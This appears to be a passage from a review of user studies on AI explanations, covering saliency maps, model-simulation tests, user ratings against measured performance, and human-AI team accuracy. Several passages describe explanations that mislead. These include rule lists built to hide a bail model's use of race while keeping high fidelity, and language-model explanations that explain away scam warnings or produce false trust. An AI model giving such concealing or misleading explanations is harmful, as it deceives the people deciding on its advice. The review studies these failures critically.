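A person who adopts the model's price scores 1, and one who moves halfway to it scores 0.5. Scores did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, but those models differ in both the number of features and whether people can see the coefficients. The appendix tables imply that visible coefficients raised the weight people gave the model by roughly 0.2 standard deviations (p = .001), and that using fewer features partly offset this. In the first experiment,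 visible coefficients made people follow the model slightly less closely on ordinary apartments. So showing coefficients has a small effect on how closely people follow a model, and that effect depends on the procedure.

All of these results come from one kind of model and from laypeople who earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy. The coefficients did help the researchers find the model's weak points. The researchers designed the trap apartments after seeing how much the model added to the price for each bathroom. That task is about the model itself, unlike pricing an apartment.

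### Questions about the AI and questions about the image

The same distinction appears in research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts overlap because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another.

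Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI, and the evidence was most consistent for spotting biases. People with saliency maps more often noticed that an AI was relying on an accidental feature of its images, but the maps did not help them understand why an AI confused two similar classes. Colin and colleagues (2022), whose study Müller reviewed, had participants predict an AI's output in three experiments. Maps helped when the AI was biased and when it was correctly telling similar leaves apart, but not when it kept confusing two species of fox. The same kind of explanation can therefore help in one forward simulation test and not in another.

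Saliency maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether they were naming everyday objects or telling similar birds apart. Some apparent benefits came from comparing people with random guessing. The main exception was in teaching, where people who saw the maps while learning to distinguish categories did better on a later test.

In tasks about the AI, the maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image they helped mostly when the AI was right. This is a problem for using the first kind of task as a proxy for the second, because a decision-maker most needs help when the AI is wrong. A map may show that the AI relied on the wrong part of an image, yet still make someone who is unsure what the image shows more likely to accept the AI's answer.

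The evidence for this contrast is indirect. Only four of the 68 studies used both kinds of task, so most of the comparison is between studies that also differed in their images, participants and AI systems. Müller counted outcomes without accounting for their size, and only about half of the studies reported statistical tests. The review also shows that predicting an AI is sometimes close to the actual job rather than a substitute for it, as when a developer looks for biases or someone checks whether a vision system is safe.

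### Explanations that did not improve prediction

Explanations sometimes fail even on the proxy task. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 people an unusually good chance to learn how a model behaved. Participants guessed whether the model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence, watching its output change as they typed. During training, some also saw highlights on words that had influenced the model. A test round without highlights followed every two training reviews, so that people would not forget what they had learned.

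None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions, not even the coefficients of a simple linear model. For BERT, a neural language model, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and between 55.7% and 60.5% with the other methods. Arora and colleagues cite similar results from Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), who studied systems that answer questions about pictures, and from Hase and Bansal's tests on text. But Arora and colleagues' study had about 25 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

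Results differed on the editing task, where the most effective explanation combined highlights with a list of words that generally pushed the model towards "genuine" or "fake". People who had trained with it changed the model's classification in 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had trained without explanations. They had evidently learned something about the model, though their prediction scores did not show it. A null result on forward simulation therefore does not prove that an explanation taught people nothing. But the editing task does not measure decision quality either, because participants never had to judge whether a review was fake, and fooling the detector is a different skill from using it well to make that judgment.

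### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and since 2025 several teams have tested whether these explanations help predict the models' other answers. None of the five tests described here measured decisions, and only two involved people.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people check whether points from GPT-4 Turbo's explanations also appeared in its outputs for related inputs. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the points appeared, compared with only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. An explanation of medical advice was therefore a poor guide to what the model would advise in a similar case.

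In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about as much as chance alone could produce with 700 predictions in each phase. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Two language models given the same task improved by about 30 and 15 percentage points on a larger set of questions. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gains are weak evidence of how much people would gain.

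This matters because most of the newer tests use language models as the predictors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), five language models predicted the answers of 18 models, some of which were also among the predictors. The test used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

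gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The 18 models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of that gap, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

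Explanations can also raise these scores by giving information about the question rather than about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 18 to 24 percentage points. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18. So most of the benefit apparently came from help with the reading passage, which any capable model would have used in much the same way.

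Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising model behaviour from ordinary use and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Another language model then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models trained to behave oddly. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a good score is "not useful in itself", because anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt.

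## Ratings of trust, preference and helpfulness against measured performance

Asking people to rate an explanation takes even less effort than having them predict a model's output. In the nutrition experiments, people making decisions preferred the design that protected them less from the AI's mistakes. Several other teams have also collected ratings and an objective score from the same people, and their results help show what ratings reflect.

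Critics of ratings make three different claims. One is that people have a rough sense of what helps them but report it inconsistently, so averaging over more people would solve the problem. Another is that ratings measure something else, such as how easy an explanation is to read, and a larger sample would only measure that more precisely. The most serious claim is that higher ratings can go with worse decisions, so that a developer who picks the best-rated design picks one that makes people decide less well.

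A standard formula helps to tell noise from the other two problems. If r* is the correlation that a rating and a score would have without measurement error, the correlation that a researcher observes is about

r = r* · √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the score)

where reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). A weak observed correlation can therefore hide a strong real one, but only if at least one of the two measures is unreliable.

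### Ratings and predictions of a model's output

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They were to judge this regardless of whether the model's answer was right.

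The table shows each method's average rating and the change, in percentage points, in the students' accuracy at predicting the model's output. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output, Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows edits that would flip the output. Composite combines these three with LIME.

| Method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change | Income: rating | Income: change |
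|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

On the income data, LIME had both the highest rating and the only statistically significant gain in the table, but Composite ranked second in ratings and last in gains. The rank correlation between ratings and gains is 0.4 for reviews and 0.3 for income, which is weak evidence with only five methods.

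In their own analysis, Hase and Bansal compared ratings with individual answers in the counterfactual test, where students predicted outputs for edited inputs. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. They found no evidence that ratings predict correctness, but they add that they have not shown the absence of a link. This caution is justified because, at the top of those ranges, an explanation rated 6 would go with roughly 15 points more accuracy than one rated 3, which would make ratings quite useful.

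The ratings in this study could therefore just be noisy. The study also compares ratings with correct answers rather than with how much the explanations improved people's answers, and some items are easy even without an explanation. Because the score comes from a proxy task, the result doesn't directly measure how well people decide.

Perhaps these ratings failed because the question had too little to do with the task. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) wrote a questionnaire about predicting a system's output, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They showed 200 online workers 20 of a classifier's verdicts on restaurant reviews, half of them wrong. The workers then predicted the classifier's verdicts on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

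People's questionnaire ratings of how well they could predict the classifier had a correlation of 0.05 with how well they actually predicted it. Noise in the questionnaire cannot explain this, because its reliability was 0.87. With a sample of 200 people, the correlation between the two scores in the wider population could plausibly be as high as 0.19. Even then, if the prediction score had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for noise in both measures would give a correlation below 0.3. The questionnaire therefore mostly measured something other than the ability to predict.

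People felt better able to predict the classifier when they saw important words shaded in the text than when they saw the same information as a bar chart, but the format made no significant difference to their predictions. Adding randomness to the classifier made their predictions worse but did not reduce their sense that they could predict it. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the system.

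Ratings appeared more informative in their regression. Once it accounted for trust and other measures, people who felt more able to predict the classifier did predict it moderately better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. The result for trust is plausible, since someone who trusts a classifier expects it to be right, and this one had been wrong on half the examples. But the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.56), and a regression on correlated measures can give them opposite signs even when neither predicts performance on its own. The same pattern would need to appear in another sample before anyone relied on it.

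### Ratings that tracked speed

Ratings agreed best with an objective measure in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Online workers read sets of rules that an imaginary system used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. The setting was fictional so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked a recommendation, or judged whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. After each answer, and before learning whether it was correct, they rated the rules from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard).

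Difficulty ratings and response times rose together as the rules became more complex. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds and 0.18 to 0.25 rating points. Each extra line added about one second and 0.05 points, although the effect of length on time was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. A designer could have learned from the ratings that new concepts are harder for people to handle than extra lines.

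None of these changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, and the differences were too small to show whether satisfaction tracks accuracy. Accuracy did differ between the kinds of question, and the ratings matched those differences. People made the most mistakes on questions about a changed situation and also rated those the hardest.

This result may not extend far, for two reasons. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers who finish faster earn more per hour, which may be why they liked the quicker explanations. The explanations were also the system's actual rules, so they could not misrepresent the system, whereas a real explanation can be easy to read and still misrepresent the model.

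### Helpful highlights, worse matches

Scientific conference organisers have to match each submitted paper to a reviewer who knows the subject, often using a model that scores how similar the paper is to each reviewer's past work. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what else would help. Because organisers are hard to recruit, the researchers gave 271 online participants a stand-in task. Participants read a summary and had up to three minutes to choose which of three news articles it described. Each article had a similarity score beside it.

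On the 12 hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in details. The highest-scoring article was the right one a third of the time, no better than guessing. One group saw only the scores, as an advice-only baseline. Another also saw highlights from SHAP, a popular explanation method, which marks words that raised or lowered the score. The other three groups saw highlights that did not explain the model. For one, a summarising program called BERTSum marked three key sentences in each article. The other two used tools the researchers had built to mark sentences resembling the summary.

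People who saw only the scores got 46.6% of the hard questions right. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP and 36.7% with BERTSum, but rose to 58.6% with the better of the purpose-built tools. Over 12 questions, that is about 1.4 fewer correct answers with SHAP and about 1.4 more with the purpose-built tool. Yet most people in every group that saw highlights said the highlights were helpful.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with prediction scores, because participants made a choice that was right or wrong. But the choice was simplified. Chen and Talwalkar, two of the researchers, describe the study as using "proxy tasks and users", and the results could differ when real papers are matched to reviewers.

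The result shows that a majority calling a tool "helpful" is no evidence of benefit. It does not quite show that ratings are inversely related to benefit, since most people also approved of the tools that helped them. The study's design suggests why the ratings were uninformative, because each participant saw only one version of the task, and judging whether highlights helped requires knowing how one would have done without them.

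A more specific question was a little better at revealing which highlights did harm. When Kim and colleagues asked which information had helped most, a majority chose the highlights in every group except the SHAP group, where opinions were divided. SHAP users also complained most about the number of highlights. A researcher could have spotted the problem with SHAP from these answers, but not the problem with BERTSum, which did nearly as much harm. BERTSum also increased the time people spent on each hard question from 41.7 to 48.9 seconds, so its users cannot have approved of it because it saved time, as people may have in the alien experiments.

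### Trust in a biased model

Ratings can be misleading when someone chooses what an explanation leaves out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or reoffend on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

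They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a short list of if-then rules. Each list reached the same verdict as the model for at least 97% of defendants. Such close agreement, called fidelity, does not require an explanation to use the same facts as the model. Suppose two facts about a person, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model and its explanation could be

model: high risk if x₂ ≥ 0

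explanation: high risk if x₁ ≥ 0

These agree on every case, so the explanation has perfect fidelity. If x₂ is race and x₁ is a variable correlated with it, the explanation also hides the use of race. The match is less exact in real data, but several permitted variables together can often stand in for a forbidden one.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

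| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted facts only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but a gap between 9.1% and 70% would rarely arise by chance. A developer who chose the most trusted of the three explanations would have chosen one that concealed the bias.

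The students applied a sensible standard, but what they had read described the model badly. The study also has no performance score, since nobody made a bail decision. It compares the students' judgements with those of people who were better informed because they saw the model itself. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations of the model, and only one student trusted it.

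An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, found that only some ratings reveal when an explanation is misleading. They had a language model explain warnings about scam messages that a detector had correctly flagged. Some explanations showed why the suspicious words were dangerous. Others cited the same kind of evidence but explained it away, for example by describing an alarming message about a suspended bank account as "a routine banking security procedure".

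For explanations that cited the detector's evidence, 28 raters scored the misleading versions 1.41 points lower on a five-point scale of helpfulness. They scored them only 0.39 points lower for being grounded in the message, which was not statistically significant, though a drop of up to 0.94 would also fit the data. Raters could apparently see that an explanation quoted the message and still find it unhelpful, so asking them only about evidence would have missed most of the problem.

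The helpfulness scores may overstate what people would notice in practice. The rating guide defined helpfulness as helping the user understand "why the message is risky", which reveals that the message is risky, a hint that someone reading a real message doesn't have. An and colleagues did not test whether the misleading explanations would lead anyone to fall for the scam.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

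Ratings can also conflict with each other. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied contrastive explanations, which give only the reasons that explain why a system did one thing instead of another. In one example, a full explanation of why a coffee-fetching agent took its own staff card lists six reasons, while the contrastive explanation of why it took that card instead of a colleague's lists two.

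After exclusions, 104 people judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three scenarios each. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in another two, with no clear preference in the rest. Yet people who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones did. Explanations did not significantly raise trust compared with no explanation, and in two scenarios full explanations made people less confident that the system had acted correctly. These outcomes are all self-reported, including those that Winikoff counts as effectiveness, so the study cannot show whether preference or trust better predicts performance.

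Winikoff's study provides some direct evidence that trust ratings are noisy. Winikoff measured trust with a single question after each scenario and a longer questionnaire after each system. Of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, 27 were excluded because their answers on the two measures differed by at least two points out of ten. A researcher who asked only the single question could not have identified these inconsistent answers.

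The largest recent dataset comparing people's preferences with their performance concerns plans, not explanations. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered maths and trivia questions using plans, which were step-by-step instructions from language models. For each of 300 questions, people compared two plans, picked the one they expected to help more, and then received one of the two at random. The researchers used 4,388 attempts to work out which plan let people answer more accurately and quickly, allowing for differences in skill.

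The more popular plan was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions. With 150 questions in each subject, neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. Noise could explain some of this weak match, since each plan had only about seven attempts, too few to be sure which of the two was more helpful. But people also did about as well with the plan they had picked as with the one they had rejected, and noise is a less likely explanation for that result because it pools thousands of attempts.

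People seem to have judged the plans partly by their length, preferring those with fewer steps in both trivia and maths. Shorter plans did help in trivia, so the preference was a reasonable guide there, but length made no difference in maths. For one maths question, everyone chose a plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary rounding step at the end. People sometimes preferred the worse plan on individual questions, but overall their preferences were closer to uninformative than to consistently wrong.

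Confidence can also diverge from accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence increased over the three stages. Judging from the test statistics, the sample was only about 27 people. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so something other than the explanation may have raised their confidence.

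People's opinions of explanations may not match how they treat the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants generally welcomed explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on advice. But explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how they scored on a trust questionnaire. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge.

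*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the predictions already relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones. If asked whether an explanation had influenced them, participants could have truthfully said yes, but their answers would have been a poor measure of whether they decided better.

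### When a rating is the right outcome

Ratings measure a user's experience directly, since only the person using a system can report how tiring it is or whether they would choose to use it again. Despite their results, Balepur and colleagues argue that preferences still matter, because designing only for measured benefit risks producing a paternalistic tool that people dislike.

Ratings can also show why people may not adopt something that works. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes but felt that they had learned less. Test scores alone would have shown the benefit but not why students might resist these classes. The same may apply to interfaces that make people think before they see the AI's advice, since users tend to dislike these interfaces.

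Trust is harder to treat as a goal in itself, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In Winikoff's scenarios the robot and the drone were trustworthy, so higher trust could count as a success. The law students' trust in their model rose far more, but nearly all of those who saw the model's actual rules rejected it.

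## Whether explanations help a team beat both the person and the AI

Neither ratings nor simulation scores can show whether a person and an AI decide better together than either does alone. Bansal and colleagues tested this directly in one large experiment, after reviewing the results of earlier experiments.

### Teams that did worse than their AI

Earlier researchers had reported that people decided better with an AI that explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues compared those results with the AI's own scores. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the gap between the person and the AI the team closed. Complementary performance, where the team beats both the person and the AI, requires more than 100%.

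| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
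| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

In each case, the AI would have done better without the person. The table also can't show how much the explanations contributed, because the people working alone had no advice.

A large gap in ability makes complementary performance unlikely. On a yes-or-no question, with A again standing for the AI's accuracy and p and q for the shares of its correct and wrong recommendations that people accept, the team beats the AI only if people correct more answers than they spoil:

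(1 − A)·(1 − q) > A·(1 − p)

To beat an AI that is right 87% of the time, people must reject its wrong recommendations at nearly seven times the rate at which they reject its correct ones. Someone who can tell fake reviews from real ones only 51% of the time is unlikely to manage this. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, their own judgement would conflict with 51% of its wrong recommendations and 49% of its correct ones, so they would do best to accept every recommendation.

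Bansal and colleagues note that a weaker partner can still help if the two make different mistakes, though the benefit is harder to detect. They found one possible exception to the pattern, Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 study of book recommendations. But that study did not compare explanations with something simpler, such as the book's title or the system's rating.

### An experiment with evenly matched partners

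Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, people judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. About 100 people per condition remained after screening, which removed 16% of recruits from the review tasks and 65% from the LSAT task.

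In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers picked reviews on which the AI scored 84% and LSAT questions on which it scored 65%. To encourage people to do better than the AI, they paid five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Nobody could earn either bonus by copying the AI. The incentive was weaker on the LSAT, where copying the AI was enough for the second of three bonuses. After every answer, participants were told whether they were right, so they could learn how far to trust the AI.

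One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, as an advice-only baseline. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which followed one of three strategies:

- A one-sided explanation supported only the recommended answer. For a review, it highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.
- A two-sided explanation also supported the next most likely answer, in a different colour.
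- An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not. For reviews, the switch came at the AI's median confidence, about 89%.

The adaptive strategy came from a pilot study in which one-sided explanations made people accept more of the AI's mistakes. This effect was weaker with two-sided explanations.

For the reviews, the researchers generated highlights with LIME. One of them also picked a short, convincing phrase for each side, to test whether better explanations would help. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so they condensed the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote similar arguments for the wrong ones.

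### Confidence scores did as well

On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw one-sided explanations scored 88%. On all three tasks, every group with AI help outscored both the people alone and the AI alone. No kind of explanation significantly increased this advantage, including adaptive explanations and those the researchers wrote themselves.

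For the beer reviews, the published standard deviations imply that the true effect of one-sided explanations was probably between a loss of about 2.5 percentage points and a gain of about half a point. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for these explanations and reviews. The LSAT result is less precise because each person answered only 20 questions.

Confidence scores were a strong rival because they showed where the AI's mistakes were likely to be. In both sets of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 cases where it was more confident and on 18 of the other 25. Suppose a person accepted all the confident recommendations and answered the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy that unaided people achieved on beer reviews. Their overall score would be

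(24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50 = 0.89

This matches the score of the group that saw confidence without explanations. The match may be partly luck, since reviews that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, and few participants described using such a rule. Of the 409 whose comments the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned using the confidence scores and 24 described a cut-off. Only 17, about 5% of those who had explanations, said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, as the designers of explanations hope people will.

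Confidence scores work this well only if they are accurate. The AI's original scores for the reviews were inaccurate, so the researchers adjusted them using separate data. If a developer skips this step, the scores are much less useful for spotting the AI's mistakes.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

One-sided explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those was enough to cancel a loss of five points on the other eight. Average accuracy could therefore stay the same while people missed more of the AI's mistakes.

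On book reviews, by contrast, one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, although this added less than a point to overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then became more sceptical of its advice. One participant said they followed the AI for a few rounds but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". Among participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% mostly ignored the AI on book reviews, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.

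The AI's advice also helped less on book reviews, where it raised accuracy by only 2.2% relative to working alone, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT. A plausible but unproven reason is that the AI was seldom right about reviews that people found hard. The paper is not fully consistent about this. In one place it says the reviews the AI got wrong were easy for people, and in another it says that people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

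*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) presents a mathematical model of trust that suggests why an AI's obvious mistakes matter. The model assumes that people who are unsure follow an AI less often if it has contradicted them on cases where they felt confident. Under this assumption, an AI that specialises in people's weak areas can lose their trust through errors elsewhere, so they ignore its advice where they most need it. Amin and colleagues tested the idea in simulations but did not test explanations.

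Explanations may still help in settings unlike the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Its participants were crowd workers with no specialist knowledge, and the researchers had removed ambiguous reviews. Participants could learn how reliable the AI was from immediate feedback, which many real decisions do not provide. The highlights came from LIME and a language model of that period, and a list of influential words may be little help to someone who can read the review. The researchers measured only accuracy, although some participants said the highlights helped them read faster.

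### Benefits from similar examples

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reported that people and an AI together were more accurate than either alone on images of everyday objects and birds. For each set of images, about 350 people judged whether the AI's label was correct. Some saw similar images from the AI's training data, with the matching parts marked. These explanations helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than the other methods tested did.

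The advice-only baseline showed a label and a confidence score, but these came from a different AI from the ones that gave explanations. Its mistakes and confidence scores could also have differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The complementary result also came from a different way of working, in which the AI labelled the images it was confident about and people checked the rest. This beat both the AI alone and people checking every image, but those people also had the AI's help, and nobody worked unaided. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using the AI's confidence to divide the work.

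Examples also did best in an experiment by Chen and colleagues that *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises. They were the only explanations that improved people's accuracy, both on tables of personal data and on texts. According to the summary, the comparison group had no AI advice, so there was no advice-only baseline. The groups shown examples and highlighted features both had advice, so the experiment gives better evidence that examples beat highlighted features than that examples beat advice alone.

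### Fairness in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) measured whether explanations made decisions fairer. They asked 48 American laypeople to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles were based on real criminal records. The researchers balanced the profiles so that neither race nor sex was related to reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with only an AI's recommendation as a baseline, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group.

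The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and made the charts from random numbers. Neither could help anyone identify the right decision, and accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The apparent benefit was in fairness, which they measured as the difference in each participant's accuracy between decisions about black and white candidates, ignoring its direction.

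| Condition | Decisions per person | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

The last column shows the calculated gap for a completely unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. With only four decisions about each racial group, such a person will often do better on one group by luck, and the gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The observed gaps are no larger than luck would produce, so they are not evidence that the charts reduced bias. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests that the effect was large.

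The share of parole denials that were correct also appeared to rise, from 45% alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts, but this result has a similar problem. Half of the candidates had reoffended and people working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of their denials must have been correct. The 45% must come from averaging individual scores, some of which would have rested on very few denials. Participants also rated the system less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than with recommendations alone (73), although the part with charts was twice as long.

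### Explanations from language models

Language models can now write explanations for tasks where Bansal and colleagues had to write their own. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* is the preregistered experiment that found more reliance but no meaningful gain in accuracy. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a class, using predictions from GPT-4o. Of those who saw only the predictions, 30% did better than the AI, compared with 31% of those who also saw neutral explanations and about 23% of those who saw persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance. The neutral explanations also raised reliance the most, so an explanation did not have to be written to persuade for people to follow the AI more often.

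In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had produced from documents. The comparison group had the AI's answer and the full document, so they could check the answer but had no explanation. People who instead saw relevant passages worked faster and were about as accurate. A language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also saved time, but it made people trust the AI too much and lowered their accuracy.

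*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and maths problems that most participants could not solve. Each participant judged whether eight AI answers were correct, and four were. Each condition, including an advice-only baseline that showed just the answer, had 25 participants.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
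|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The model's full reasoning produced an equally large difference in acceptance between correct and wrong answers, and the summary also raised acceptance of correct answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but with so few people, the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

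Developers can also train a model to write explanations that improve decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 21,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a text. They used these to build a simulator of human decisions, then rewarded a language model for explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a test with 1,277 new participants, people who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, and those who also saw the trained model's explanations were right 63.8% of the time. The untrained model's explanations barely helped, with people right 51.2% of the time. Training on people's preferences produced explanations that people liked better, but people who saw them were right only about 54% of the time.

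This is an improvement in decisions, but the experiment didn't test showing people only the model's verdict. The explanations listed features to look for and never stated that verdict. But after training, 81% of the explanations for AI-written texts pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with less than 40% for the other methods, so the explanations may have helped mainly by hinting at the answer. Shu and colleagues also trained a version of the same model for its own accuracy. It identified 85.6% of texts correctly, so telling people its verdict might have helped them more. As in the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues collected, the AI alone did much better than people with its help.

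Explanations showed their clearest benefit over advice alone in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which again used LSAT questions. The researchers gave 80 university students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. They reused the explanations written by Bansal and colleagues.

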